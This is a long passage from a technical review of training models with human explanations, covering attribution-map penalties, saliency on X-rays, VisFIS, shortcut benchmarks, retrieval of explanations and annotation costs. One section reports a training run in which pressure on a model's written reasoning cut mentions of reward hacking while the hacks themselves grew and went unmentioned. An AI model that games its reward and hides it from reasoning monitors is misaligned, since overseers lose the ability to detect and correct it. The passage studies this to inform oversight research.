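The same control can be run in a prompt, without changing the model's weights. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) prompted language models with a few examples, each paired with an explanation written for a different example. Explanations swapped within a dataset had mixed effects, while explanations from a different dataset consistently lowered accuracy compared with the study's best-matched explanations. An explanation from the same dataset can still show the model what kind of reasoning the task needs, even if it gives the wrong reason for the example beside it.

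## Does a model with the right explanation use the right evidence?

Explanation penalties assume that an attribution map describes what a network relies on, and that the map can't change unless the network's behaviour changes too. A person compares the map with the evidence that ought to matter and finds a fault, such as a large gradient on a grey square. If both assumptions hold, training that removes the fault from the map also stops the network from relying on the square.

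A small calculation breaks this assumption. Suppose a shortcut x₂ is always either 1 or −1, and the network adds h(x₂) to its score. If h(x₂) = x₂, the gradient is 1 and the penalty is positive. Training could replace this function with

h(x₂) = (3x₂ − x₂³)/2

whose gradient, 3(1 − x₂²)/2, is zero at both 1 and −1. The penalty disappears, but h(1) is still 1 and h(−1) is still −1, so every prediction is the same as before. The classification loss even favours such a solution over giving up the shortcut, because the shortcut still helps to predict the training labels. Heo and colleagues saw a milder version when their network's boundary curved between the training points.

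A real network with the right explanation may or may not use the right evidence. Finding out requires a measure of behaviour that doesn't depend on the explanation map, such as accuracy on data where the shortcut no longer works.

### Maps and predictions on X-rays

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested the common view that a network whose saliency map covers the right anatomy will also work on unfamiliar images. They used one artificial task and two medical ones.

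In the artificial task, each image contains one or two crosses, and the class is the number of crosses. In the training images, the position of a box in one of the bottom corners also indicates the class, but the positions are reversed in the test images. One medical task is to recognise an enlarged heart. In training, 90% of the sick patients come from one collection of X-rays and 10% from another, and the test set reverses these proportions. The other medical task is to recognise pneumonia, with the same kind of reversal between X-rays taken from the front and from the back.

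The researchers compared ordinary training with four methods that use masks of the relevant region:

- Rationale-only training uses images in which the pixels outside the mask are shuffled. The test images are intact.
- ActDiff shows the network both the full image and the shuffled copy, and penalises the distance between its internal representations of the two.
- GradMask penalises gradients outside the mask, using the difference between the scores of the two classes.
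- The gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues does the same with the sum of the log-probabilities.

Performance is the AUC, the probability that the network gives a random sick patient a higher score than a random healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5, and always ranking the sick patient lower gives 0. Overlap is the area shared by the mask and an equal number of pixels with the largest gradients, divided by the total area the two cover.

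On the crosses, ordinary training produced an AUC of 0, because the network had learned only the box. Networks whose maps overlapped more with the crosses generally had a higher AUC, as the argument for penalties implies. The network from rationale-only training was an exception. It had never seen the box and generalised well, but its maps still marked the box in the test images.

The X-rays gave a different picture. The table shows averages over ten training runs.

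| Training | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Rationale-only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

For pneumonia, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, while its overlap with the doctors' boxes fell slightly. GradMask had the best overlap but did no better than guessing. It had apparently stopped relying on the direction of the X-ray without learning to recognise the disease. Across all runs, Viviano and colleagues found no positive correlation between overlap and AUC on either medical task.

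Some rows aren't relevant to the argument. Ross and colleagues' penalty barely changed the maps, so its poor results don't show what happens when a map improves. The heart mask was a large circle that cut off the edges of the image, where the two collections differ visibly, so a high overlap with the mask doesn't mean the network had found the heart. The pneumonia boxes are better evidence because they mark the signs of disease.

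Viviano and colleagues suggest two reasons why the quality of the map did not always match performance. A network can learn a useful visual pattern inside the mask and then respond to similar patterns outside it, which makes the map look wrong. A shortcut can also lie inside the mask. For example, the direction of an X-ray affects how the lungs look, so a network could rely on the right region but the wrong feature. They caution that their datasets were small and the shifts unusually large.

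When the pneumonia data contained no misleading correlation, both methods performed worse than ordinary training, which reached an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.60 for ActDiff and 0.50 for rationale-only training. A network trained only on images with shuffled surroundings may perform poorly on a complete X-ray.

### The four objectives of VisFIS

One remedy is to train on complete images and highlighted regions together. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, did this for visual question answering and added three other uses of the same highlights. Write e for the highlight, x_e for a picture in which only the highlighted regions remain, x_u for one in which only the other regions remain, and a for the attribution map, scaled so that its squares add up to 1. Their method adds four terms to the ordinary loss, each with its own weight:

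- Rationale-only training, −log p(y | x_e), asks for the correct answer from the highlighted regions alone. The paper calls this objective "sufficiency", but it is a training loss and differs from the ERASER measure of that name.
- Uncertainty, KL(uniform ‖ p(· | x_u)), is zero when the network considers all answers equally likely without the highlighted regions.
- Invariance, Σ |a_d| over the regions outside the highlight, penalises attribution in the wrong places.
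- Alignment, 1 − cos(a, e), penalises any difference in direction between the map and the highlight.

Suppose a picture has three regions, the highlight is (1, 0, 0) and the map is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The invariance term is 0.8 and the alignment term is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. A change in the gradients alone could reduce both to zero, as in the calculation with h. Rationale-only training and uncertainty depend on the network's outputs for altered pictures, so changing the map is not enough to satisfy them.

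Ying and colleagues tested the method on three datasets: computer-generated scenes with exact masks (CLEVR-XAI), photographs with the relevant objects marked (GQA), and photographs that people had sharpened region by region (VQA-HAT). The table gives percentage accuracy on test sets whose mix of question types differs from that of the training data.

| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
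| Labels only | 36.8 | 31.8 | 28.8 |
| Labels, with random regions removed | 39.1 | 31.7 | 29.3 |
| HINT's ranking loss | 38.0 | 32.0 | 27.4 |
| VisFIS | 43.8 | 34.9 | 31.2 |
| VisFIS with random highlights | 33.3 | 29.9 | 27.5 |

VisFIS did worse than ordinary training when the highlights were random, so their content mattered. For HINT, random cues had worked as well as human ones. But the gain from VisFIS depended on the network. With LXMERT, a stronger pretrained model, accuracy on the shifted CLEVR-XAI questions rose only from 73.8% to 74.8%.

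Each objective also helped when used alone on CLEVR-XAI. Alignment added 4.8 points, rationale-only training 4.1, invariance 2.1 and uncertainty 1.5. But removing random regions of the images, which needs no highlights, added 2.3 points, so over half of the gain from rationale-only training may have come from training on incomplete images.

Objectives based on behaviour can also have unintended solutions. The network trained with the uncertainty objective gave the right answer from the highlighted regions alone only 10.8% of the time, compared with 48.8% for ordinary training. It had probably learned to be unsure whenever any region was blanked out, whether or not the evidence was still there.

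### When does a plausible map go with a correct answer?

The most accurate network, trained with all four objectives, did not have the most plausible maps, which suggests that better maps were not the reason for these gains. Ying and colleagues measured plausibility as the rank correlation between the map and the human scores. It was 0.29 after ordinary training, 0.37 with alignment alone and 0.23 with all four objectives. Across their CLEVR-XAI models, the correlation between average plausibility and accuracy was 0.14, with a margin of error of 0.19.

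They then divided about four million individual predictions into three groups by the faithfulness of the explanation, using ERASER's measures. In the most faithful group, a prediction had about a 90% chance of being correct if its explanation was maximally plausible, and about a 12.5% chance if it was minimally plausible. In the least faithful group, plausibility made almost no difference.

This makes sense if a faithful map reveals what the network used. When such a map matches the human highlight, the network used the right region and usually answers correctly. An unfaithful map reveals little about what the network used, so a match is uninformative. Ying and colleagues conclude that highlights improve accuracy by making faithful explanations more plausible. Their data are consistent with this but don't establish it, and they acknowledge that the trends need not be causal. For example,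 an easy question could lead to both a correct answer and a map that matches the highlight.

More direct tests of evidence use were also less informative than one might hope, because on this dataset they did not improve predictions of a model's accuracy on the shifted questions. The researchers measured accuracy on highlighted regions alone, confidence when those regions were missing, and whether changes elsewhere altered the answer. Ordinary test accuracy had a correlation of 0.863 with accuracy on the shifted questions, and a predictor that also used the three tests reached 0.852. The tests can still show how a model uses a picture.

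### Three shortcuts and four measures

In those experiments the shift concerned the questions, so a network could do badly without relying on a misleading part of the picture. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, put the shortcut into the picture and controlled its strength. They pasted small images of clothing onto photographs, and the task was to name the garment. The class also had a matching cue of one of three kinds:

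- a coloured patch in the upper left corner;
- a type of background, such as photographs of one kind of animal or vehicle;
- a colour tint over the whole image.

The cue matched the garment in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. With ten classes, a random cue would match 10% of the time. The researchers trained two kinds of network, a ResNet18 from scratch and a vision transformer pretrained on a large collection of photographs. They tested the four VisFIS objectives separately and together, using the garment's exact outline as the highlight.

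They measured four things. The simplest was accuracy on images with random cues. To measure reliance, they gave the network the garment alone and then the cue alone, and subtracted the accuracies:

Φ = A_garment − A_cue

A network that recognises 70% of the garments and gets 40% right from the cue has a Φ of 30 points. Plausibility was the share of the attribution that fell inside the garment, calculated separately with six explanation methods. Three of these methods use gradients, and the other three, including LIME, alter the image.

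The last measure was faithfulness. A program erases the image step by step, once starting with the pixels that the map rates most important and once with the least important. With L_i = 1 if the prediction is still the same after i steps in the least-important-first order, and M_i defined in the same way for the other order, the score is

Σᵢ (L_i − M_i) × [(n − i + 1)/n]³

where n is the number of steps. For pixel maps each step erases 5% of the image, so n is 20. The first step then has a weight of 1 and the tenth a weight of only 0.17. A map scores well if erasing the supposedly important pixels changes the prediction early and erasing the others doesn't.

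Rationale-only training raised average accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points and shifted reliance towards the garment. The objectives that act on the map, invariance and alignment, raised plausibility by up to 14 points on average, but accuracy by at most 1.6. So the methods that most improved the maps did less to correct behaviour than rationale-only training did. The transformer had less room to improve but broadly followed the same pattern.

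The accuracy gains are probably somewhat overstated. For every method and shortcut, Dembinsky and colleagues tried five strengths and reported the one that was most accurate on images with random cues. Someone who doesn't know the shortcut wouldn't have such images to choose with. Even with this advantage, the gains were small when the cue was weak and negligible when there was no cue. Some gains came with lower accuracy on images where the cue still worked, as expected from a network that uses it less.

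Plausibility also improved much more consistently for the three gradient-based methods than for those that alter the image. Training had targeted the input gradient, so explanations closely related to it changed most. If the networks had shifted to relying on the garment, the other methods should have shown this more clearly.

Dembinsky and colleagues relate this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise it. If a network is trained only on labels, agreement with a highlight may be a reasonable sign that it uses good evidence. Once agreement is part of the loss, training can increase it without improving the network's use of evidence.

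Alignment had given the largest single gain in the VisFIS experiments, so the two studies disagree about its value. Differences between their tasks could explain this. The VisFIS networks worked with a limited number of image regions that another program had already detected and described, and their misleading cue was in the wording of the questions. Guiding them towards the right region may have made them use the picture more overall. In the clothing images, a network can use the garment and the shortcut at the same time. Combining the four objectives didn't reliably add up their benefits either, though the researchers reused the weights chosen for each objective separately instead of tuning them for the combination.

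### Why a tint survives the mask

Rationale-only training worked best on patches and strong background cues. A cut-out that keeps only the garment excludes a patch in the corner of the image, so the network has to classify the garment by its appearance. When the whole image is tinted, however, the cut-out garment is tinted too. If red goes with shirts in 95% of the training images, it also does in 95% of the cut-outs, so training on them doesn't teach the network to ignore the colour.

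A penalty on the map has the same problem. If a network uses the tint of the garment's own pixels, all its attribution can fall inside the outline and look perfectly plausible, even though the network relies entirely on colour. Rieger and colleagues encountered this problem with coloured digits, and Stammer and colleagues with grey cubes. Randomly changing the tint while keeping the label would address the shortcut directly, but whoever trains the network would have to know that colour was the problem.

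### Why faithfulness sometimes fell

When the background cue matched the label 95% of the time, rationale-only training made the ResNet more accurate on random cues and more reliant on the garment, but the faithfulness score fell for all six explanation methods. Training with all four objectives on images with a strong patch cue also lowered faithfulness across explanation methods, even though accuracy, reliance and plausibility all improved.

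Dembinsky and colleagues think training moved the explanation further towards the garment than it moved the network's behaviour. If the network now relies mostly on the garment but still partly on the patch, a map that marks only the garment leaves out the patch's influence, and the erasing test detects the omission. The original map may have been more faithful because it correctly marked the patch as the reason for the prediction. Faithfulness is a property of the explanation, so a network that relies on a shortcut can have a very faithful one.

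The way the score is calculated may also contribute. A patch covers few pixels, so the first step, which has the highest weight, can erase it and change the prediction. A garment is larger, and a network may still recognise it after its most important pixels are erased, so even a perfectly accurate map of the better network could score lower. This doesn't explain the result for backgrounds, where the cue covers a large area. Rationale-only training also doesn't act on the map directly, so the cause there is less clear.

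### Better targets for the map

Dembinsky and colleagues argue that a penalty on the explanation map can still be useful if its target is causally grounded, meaning that the target follows from the process that produced the data. They give the example of Talies and colleagues, whose physics-based target improved the segmentation of crack tips. A physical theory can identify which measurements carry information about the crack, while an annotator's outline may reflect only what looks important to a person.

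This defence is reasonable but incomplete. In the clothing images, the true class depends only on the garment, and the program that made the images supplied its exact outline, so the target was correct. The penalties still did little for accuracy. It also seems to matter whether the network can satisfy the penalty while keeping a useful shortcut. Talies and colleagues had no planted cue that predicted the right answer 95% of the time, so keeping its old behaviour would have helped their network less.

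The clothing benchmark is artificial, and its penalties all used the input gradient. Natural shortcuts or other attribution methods could give different results.

### Pressure on written reasoning

A language model's written reasoning is even easier than a gradient to change without changing the model's behaviour. A gradient is calculated from the network's function, so it can't change unless that function changes somewhere. Written reasoning is a separate output, so a model can learn to stop mentioning something it does while still doing it.

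To estimate how training on written reasoning affects a model, Google analysed an existing small training run that had put direct pressure on the reasoning. The run was not part of any production model. The analysis concerned reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting how its work is graded instead of doing the task properly.

According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training. Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was hacking less. But features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number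 of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ≈ 46, compared with 11.2 at the start).

In a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. This suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning hacking, though there was only one run of each kind. Unlike a penalty on attribution maps, this pressure gives the model no information about which evidence to use, and the model continued to take shortcuts.

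## When is an explanation worth collecting?

An annotator could spend the time it takes to explain labels on labelling more examples instead. An explanation is therefore worth collecting if it improves the model more than those extra labels would, or if it corrects a fault that more labels would not fix. Hase and Bansal built an artificial task in which they could compare explanations directly with extra labels.

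### Counting the right numbers

Each input in the task is a sequence of 20 integers, and its label depends on whether one integer occurs more often than another. The first two numbers determine which integers to compare. The first, called the index, stands for two pairs of integers, and the second selects one of those pairs. For example, one sequence begins 962, 1, 80, 80, 34, 40, 99, 67, 50. The index 962 stands for the pairs (80, 40) and (17, 27), and the 1 selects the first pair. The sequence contains two 80s and one 40, so the label is 1. If the second number had been 2, the label would have depended on the seven 17s and two 27s.

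The explanation for this label is the list (962, 80, 40, 17, 27), which doesn't reveal the label because the model still has to select the pair and count. The training set had 5,000 sequences with 500 different indices, which amounts to 500 small hidden tasks with ten examples each. The irrelevant pair points to the correct label half the time.

RoBERTa trained on the sequences and labels alone scored about 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. It could do the counting, since with only a few indices it did as well as when the researchers added the relevant integers to each input. With 500 indices, it had too few examples of each to work out which integers mattered. Training on 50,000 sequences instead of 5,000 raised accuracy to 87%.

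To use the explanations, Hase and Bansal added a retriever, a network that turns each sequence and each explanation into a vector. For a new sequence x, the program finds the explanations with the most similar vectors and divides them into sets. RoBERTa reads x together with one set E at a time, and the program averages the predictions:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, E) p(E | x)

The retriever gives a larger weight p(E | x) to sets that match x better. The program never retrieves the explanation written for x, because new inputs won't have one. It can still find the right numbers because nine other training sequences share x's index and explanation.

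With retrieval, accuracy on the original 5,000 sequences exceeded 98%. Here, adding explanations was worth more than multiplying the data by ten.

The researchers then made the explanations worse. When they split each one into two halves and attached only one half to each example, accuracy was still 98% with an ideal retriever but dropped 6 to 8 points with a learned retriever. When they randomly shifted each integer in the explanations by up to 2, even an ideal retriever gave only about 92%. Removing the index from the sequences did far more harm, reducing accuracy from 98.6% to 54.7%, because nothing then connected a sequence to the right explanation.

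### When two features agree

The most obvious use for an explanation is to show a model which of two features causes the label when they occur together, as when every cow in the training images stands on grass. Hase and Bansal tested this with sequences in which two pairs of integers indicated the same label every time in training but only half the time in testing.

The explanations did not help the model choose the right pair, even when they named only the two integers that mattered. Accuracy was around 75%, which a model can reach without knowing which pair matters. If it answers 1 whenever the first integer of either pair is more frequent than the second, it is right on every sequence where the pairs agree and on half of the others.

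More surprisingly, explanations that named only the relevant integers also failed when the two pairs were unrelated in training, while the full five-number explanations gave over 99% accuracy. Hase and Bansal warn against assuming that a model interprets an explanation as a person would. RoBERTa received the two integers as two more numbers at the end of a long list, with nothing to mark them as an instruction to count. A model has to learn how to interpret an explanation, and it can't learn this from examples in which every interpretation gives the right answer.

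An explanation penalty avoids this problem because a person writes the interpretation into the loss. Ross and colleagues' penalty corrected networks whose shortcut matched the label in every training image, because the formula already defined what a mark on a grey square meant. Hase and Bansal expected large language models to learn how to interpret explanations from their general training.

### Three datasets with human explanations

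On real data, retrieval made no measurable difference. The table shows the percentage of test examples classified correctly. SemEval and TACRED, on which Wang and colleagues had tested the Neural Execution Tree, are datasets of relations between people or things.

| Dataset | Training examples | Labels only | With retrieved explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 5,000 | 84.8 | 85.0 |
| e-SNLI | 549,367 | 91.1 | 91.4 |
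| SemEval | 5,000 | 75.2 | 75.7 |
| SemEval | 7,016 | 76.9 | 76.9 |
| TACRED | 5,000 | 84.2 | 84.5 |
| TACRED | 68,124 | 88.3 | 88.6 |

Most of the differences were slightly positive, but none was statistically significant. The margins of error are about 0.7 to 1 point for e-SNLI and TACRED and 2.3 points for SemEval, so a small benefit is possible. Going from 5,000 to 10,000 labeled TACRED examples without explanations did produce a statistically significant gain of 1.3 points.

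The explanations for SemEval and TACRED came from Wang and colleagues' project, which had used them in place of many labels. The two results are compatible because Wang and colleagues used the explanations to label new text when they had few labels, while Hase and Bansal's smallest training set had 5,000 labels. With that many labels, RoBERTa had probably learned most of what a rule such as "the phrase 's husband' occurs between the names" could add.

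### Six conditions

Hase and Bansal concluded that retrieved explanations can help when six conditions hold:

1. The model can infer something it needs more easily from the input and the explanation together than from the input alone.
2. An easily computed feature, such as the index, links inputs to explanations.
3. An explanation written for one example is relevant to others.
4. The classifier can already interpret the explanations or can learn to do so from the data.
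5. The classifier is reasonably good before the retriever starts to learn.
6. The retriever is reasonably good before the classifier starts to learn.

The last two conditions concern only this method. Training failed when both networks learned from the start, and a retriever that hadn't already been trained to compare sentences never became useful. The first condition applies much more widely, because an explanation can't help if it contains only information the model already has.

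The researchers think at least one condition fails on the three real datasets, but they could not determine which. One e-SNLI example suggests two candidates. The premise describes a baby who wants to play with a guitar, the hypothesis is "A blonde baby", and the explanation is "Not all babies are blonde." RoBERTa has very likely learned this fact already, and the fact would help with few other sentence pairs.

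### The same explanations for every input

A model can also take the same fixed list of explanations with every input, so it needs no retriever. *ExpBERT* (2020) does this for tasks such as finding married couples in news text, where the explanations are short statements about the two people, for example that they went on a honeymoon. BERT encodes the sentence with each statement as a vector, and a small classifier predicts the relation from all the vectors. BERT was first trained on natural language inference, so each vector should reflect whether the sentence implies the statement.

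*ExpBERT* used 41 explanations, which took about a minute each to write, to raise the F-score for identifying married couples in text from 52.9 to 63.5. Explanations raised the score by about three points on two other tasks. *ExpBERT* also matched BERT's performance with between a third and a twentieth of the labelled data.

*Exploring Automatically Perturbed Natural Language Explanations in Relation Extraction* later showed that this depended heavily on freezing BERT's weights, as the original experiments did, so that only the small classifier learned the task. When training could also change BERT's weights, as is more common, the explanations helped less on two of the datasets and not at all on the third, which concerns diseases. They also no longer reduced the amount of labelled data needed.

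The study also replaced words in the explanations with random ones. With frozen weights, this didn't hurt performance on the disease task, even when every word was random. On the married-couples task, it reduced the benefit but didn't eliminate it. With adjustable weights, random words did about as well as the real explanations on all three datasets. Part of the original gain therefore came from giving a frozen network more varied readings of each sentence. Reading every sentence with a long list of explanations is also slow. The adjustable random contexts that can replace the list were 20 to 30 times faster.

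### Explanations in a prompt

A large language model can be given explanations in its prompt, without training on the task. In *Can language models learn from explanations in context?* (2022), Lampinen and colleagues added explanations to the worked examples for 40 difficult tasks and compared them with three matched controls. The first control scrambled the words of each explanation, the second used true statements that explained nothing, and the third moved explanations to the wrong examples.

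Real explanations improved performance more than the controls did, so the benefit did not come merely from more text or the right vocabulary. Only the largest model, with 280 billion parameters, benefited, which fits the condition that a model must be able to interpret an explanation. Explanations tuned on a small validation set helped considerably more than untuned ones, but tuning takes extra work.

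Swapping explanations between examples had less uniform effects in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, so pairing each example with its own explanation does not always matter. Current reasoning models also write their own intermediate steps before answering, so human explanations probably add less on tasks the models can already do. But a prompt needs only a few explanations, so even a small benefit can justify writing them.

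### What one distinguishing feature can save

A mathematical model can show how much an ideal explanation could save, which experiments can't. *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues, 2018) studies a program that learns to classify animals one at a time. With each prediction, the program names a similar animal it has already seen. For example, it classifies a seahorse as a mammal because of its similarity to a horse. The teacher responds only to mistakes, giving the correct class, "fish", and a feature that distinguishes the two animals, "lives in water".

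This feature only has to separate a group of fish that includes seahorses from a group of mammals that includes horses. It doesn't have to separate all fish from all mammals, since whales live in water too. The theory assumes that all possible inputs fall into m such groups, that everything in a group has the same label, and that a single feature separates any two groups with different labels. It also assumes that the teacher never makes a mistake and that the program can check every feature the teacher names.

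Under these assumptions, a simple algorithm makes at most m² mistakes. It keeps a list of rules, each with conditions and a label, and a default label for inputs that match no rule. If a rule causes a mistake, the algorithm adds the opposite of the teacher's feature to that rule's conditions. After the mistake on the seahorse, the rule for animals like the horse also requires that the animal does not live in water. If the default label causes a mistake, the algorithm adds a new rule with the teacher's feature as its only condition.

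The proof counts conditions, since every mistake adds exactly one:

- There are at most m rules. A rule continues to cover the whole group of the animal that prompted it, so no group ever needs a second one.
- Each rule has at most m conditions. It starts with one, and every later condition permanently excludes at least one of the other m − 1 groups.

With ten groups, the limit is 100 mistakes, whether there are twenty features or infinitely many. In a demonstration with 101 animals and 21 features, the program made 14 mistakes before it classified every animal correctly, even though the simulated teacher chose at random among the features that distinguished each pair.

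Dasgupta and Sabato (2020), in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback*, proved that no algorithm can do better than a constant multiple of m² in the worst case. They also allowed exceptions, such as a platypus, for which the teacher's answers may not fit the groups. Treating each exception as its own group doesn't work well, because other groups must be split so that a single feature still separates every pair. In one case, one group has to be split into more groups than there are features.

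Their algorithm instead waits until the teacher has given the same feature several times before adding it to a rule, and deletes rules that become too long. It makes at most

(m + k)((s + 1)(m − 1) + k + 2)

mistakes, where k is the number of exceptions and s is the largest number of them for which the teacher gives the same misleading feature about the same group. For ten groups the limit is 110 without exceptions and 375 with five exceptions if s is 1. A few unreliable explanations can therefore more than triple the guaranteed limit, though the number of features still doesn't matter.

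Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025), in *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, dropped the assumption about groups and allowed any set of possible teachers. They constructed a problem in which a learner given feature feedback makes at most one mistake, while a learner given only labels has no limit on its mistakes. But they also found that this advantage can be fragile when the teacher is imperfect. In ordinary online learning, if a problem has a finite mistake limit with perfect labels, some algorithm can also learn from imperfect labels with a negligible number of extra mistakes per example in the long run. They proved that this is not always true when the teacher also gives features. Their counterexample uses a cryptographic technique for splitting up a secret, so it describes a worst case rather than a typical annotator.

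### Ruling out models

Explanations in the form of gradient constraints need a different theory, because they restrict the model directly. Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, considered a learner with n labelled examples and k examples with explanations, which need no labels. Let H be all the models the learner could choose and H′ those that approximately satisfy the explanations. If the learner picks the model h in H′ with the fewest training errors, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error on new data is at most

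err(h*) + 2Rₙ(H′) + 2√(ln(4/δ)/2n)

Here h* is the best model that satisfies the explanations. In the full theorem, h* meets a slightly stricter requirement and H′ a slightly looser one, to allow for having only k explanations. Rₙ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of models can fit random labels on n examples. A flexible set has a high value, so low training error is weaker evidence that the chosen model is good.

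Ordinary training has almost the same bound, with H in place of H′. Explanations shrink the set of models, which reduces the second term. They can also increase the first term, because a wrong or overly strict explanation may exclude the best models. In theory, imperfect explanations can therefore help if they reduce the complexity term by more than they increase the best achievable error.

Pukdee and colleagues calculated the reduction for linear models. A linear model's gradient is its list of weights, so an explanation can state the approximate direction of the weights. If the weights must lie within an angle τ of that direction, and the inputs have many features and are spread evenly over a sphere, the usual bound on complexity is multiplied by about sin τ, which is 0.17 for an angle of 10 degrees. Since this bound is proportional to 1/√n, the same reduction without explanations would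 take about 33 times as many labels. The last term of the error bound doesn't shrink, so the total saving is smaller.

For a network with one hidden layer, the improvement requires a much more precise explanation. The usual bound on complexity is 2BC/√n, where B limits the total size of the output weights and C reflects the size of the inputs. The bound with explanations is 3τmC/√n, where m is now the number of hidden units and τ is the largest permitted difference from the target gradient. This bound is lower only if τ is less than 2B/(3m), which is 0.2 when B = 30 and there are 100 hidden units. The gradient must also stay this close to the target almost everywhere, not just at the examples that people have explained. Heo and colleagues' curved boundaries show that a penalty at the training points may not ensure this.

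The bound also assumes that new data come from the same source as the training data. It can show how explanations reduce the number of labels needed, but it doesn't cover what happens when a shortcut stops working.

Pukdee and colleagues' experiments are consistent with the theory that explanations matter most when labels are scarce. On a YouTube and a Yelp dataset, they took approximate gradients from simple rules, such as whether a review contains "delicious". With 150 explained examples and 500 unlabelled ones, their method beat training on labels alone in most of the settings they tried. In their artificial regression tasks, methods without explanations performed as well once they had enough data.

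### How long does a rationale take?

The theory is about numbers of labels and mistakes, but a project has to pay for annotators' time. Zaidan and colleagues timed four people as they annotated groups of 50 film reviews. A1 and A2 were paid students, and AX and AY were two of the researchers. Times are in seconds per kilobyte of text (roughly a thousand characters).

| Annotator | Label only | Label and highlights | Ratio | Highlights per review |
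|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 15 | 24 | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| A2 | 7 | 30 | 4.5 | 10.1 |
| AX | 9 | 17 | 1.9 | 6.5 |
| AY | 25 | 61 | 2.4 | 11.4 |

Highlighting roughly doubled the time for every annotator except A2, who labelled very quickly but marked twice as many phrases as A1. All four were faster when they labelled and highlighted a review in one pass than when they did the tasks separately, because they had to find some of the evidence anyway to choose a label.

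Later timings by Joshi and colleagues, for highlights, and by Hancock and colleagues, for written explanations, also gave a factor of about two.

Zaidan and colleagues expected the factor to be lower elsewhere, since highlighting eight or nine phrases to justify a single yes-or-no label is close to the worst case. McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) provide some support in *Why Is That Relevant?*. They asked workers on Mechanical Turk to judge whether web pages were relevant to a search and to copy two or three sentences that supported each judgement. Workers who had completed at least 20 tasks took an average of 29 seconds with the excerpt and 27 without it. This comparison leaves out less experienced workers, so it may understate the extra time for a small project that has to recruit new people.

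### Agreement between annotators

Different people highlight different phrases even when they agree about the label. Zaidan and colleagues counted two highlights as matching if they overlapped at all. By this generous measure, each annotator matched between 40% and 80% of another's highlights. The low figures are mostly due to some annotators marking more phrases than others. Of the phrases marked by annotator A1, who marked the fewest, 91% matched a highlight from at least one other annotator. For AY, who marked the most, the figure was 76%.

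Annotators even highlighted some of the same phrases in support of opposite labels, and a highlight doesn't record how the annotator read the phrase. AX highlighted part of a sentence beginning "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as a reason to call a review positive, while AY highlighted part of the same sentence as evidence that the review was negative. Four of AX's highlights overlapped in this way with AY's evidence for a wrong label, so the two weren't just marking different halves of a sentence.

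Low agreement among annotators is not necessarily a problem for training. If each annotator marks real evidence but misses some, combining their highlights gives a more complete set. This would explain why Kamp and colleagues mostly got better results by marking every word that any annotator had chosen.

### Explaining only some of the examples

Annotators don't have to explain every label to provide most of the benefit. With 1,600 labelled reviews, Zaidan and colleagues' classifier reached 88.5% accuracy without highlights, 91.7% with highlights on half of the reviews and 92.2% with highlights on all of them. With 800 reviews, the figures were 86.9%, 89.2% and 89.3%.

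These figures allow a rough comparison for equal amounts of work. If labelling a review takes one unit of time, and labelling and highlighting it takes two, then 1,600 units are enough for either 1,600 plain labels, with 88.5% accuracy, or 800 labelled and highlighted reviews, with 89.3%. Labelling 800 reviews and highlighting only 400 of them is a better use of time, since it takes 1,200 units and gives 89.2%. At A2's rate of 4.5 units, however, the same plan would take 2,200 units, and plain labels might be the better choice. The differences in accuracy are also small, since one percentage point represents two test reviews. In addition, a different annotator made the highlights used in training.

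The researchers found no noticeable difference between keeping every highlight on some of the reviews and keeping a random selection of highlights on all of them. They suggest that a "lazy annotator" might therefore be preferable. The most obvious phrases take the least time to find. They may also be the most useful for training, but the experiment could not test this because it chose highlights at random.

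### Better labels as a by-product

Asking for a rationale can improve the labels themselves. McDonnell and colleagues found that workers who had to copy an excerpt from the page made more reliable judgements, even when the researchers ignored the excerpts. Having to find evidence encourages people to read the page and discourages random clicking, because inventing a believable excerpt takes about as much effort as doing the task. Judgements improved further when a second worker saw the first one's answer and excerpt and could correct the answer. Discarding judgements whose excerpts overlapped little with other workers' excerpts also improved the combined labels.

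Rationales also make a dataset easier to check later. In a pilot study by McDonnell and colleagues, workers agreed with one another and with a member of the research team, but not with the official labels. Nobody could find out why, because the official labels had no rationales.

The benefit seems to depend on keeping the rationale short and easy to check. Drapeau and colleagues (2016) asked workers to justify their answers in their own words and to reconsider them after reading an opposing argument. This generally improved accuracy, but it cost so much that spending the same budget on more labels worked better.

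### Should a language model write them?

A language model can now write a rationale for far less than a person costs. For problems the model can already solve, its rationales may also be better training data. Chandra et al. and Du et al. both found generated solutions to mathematics problems more useful for training than human ones. For specialised material, people can check the generated text instead of writing it, as a medical expert did for Dukre et al.

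These results concern rationales that teach a model how to reach an answer. They don't show that a language model can identify which evidence ought to count. In Schramowski and colleagues' study of diseased leaves, for example, the biologist rejected the background as evidence. A language model given only the images and labels might have had no basis for doing so.
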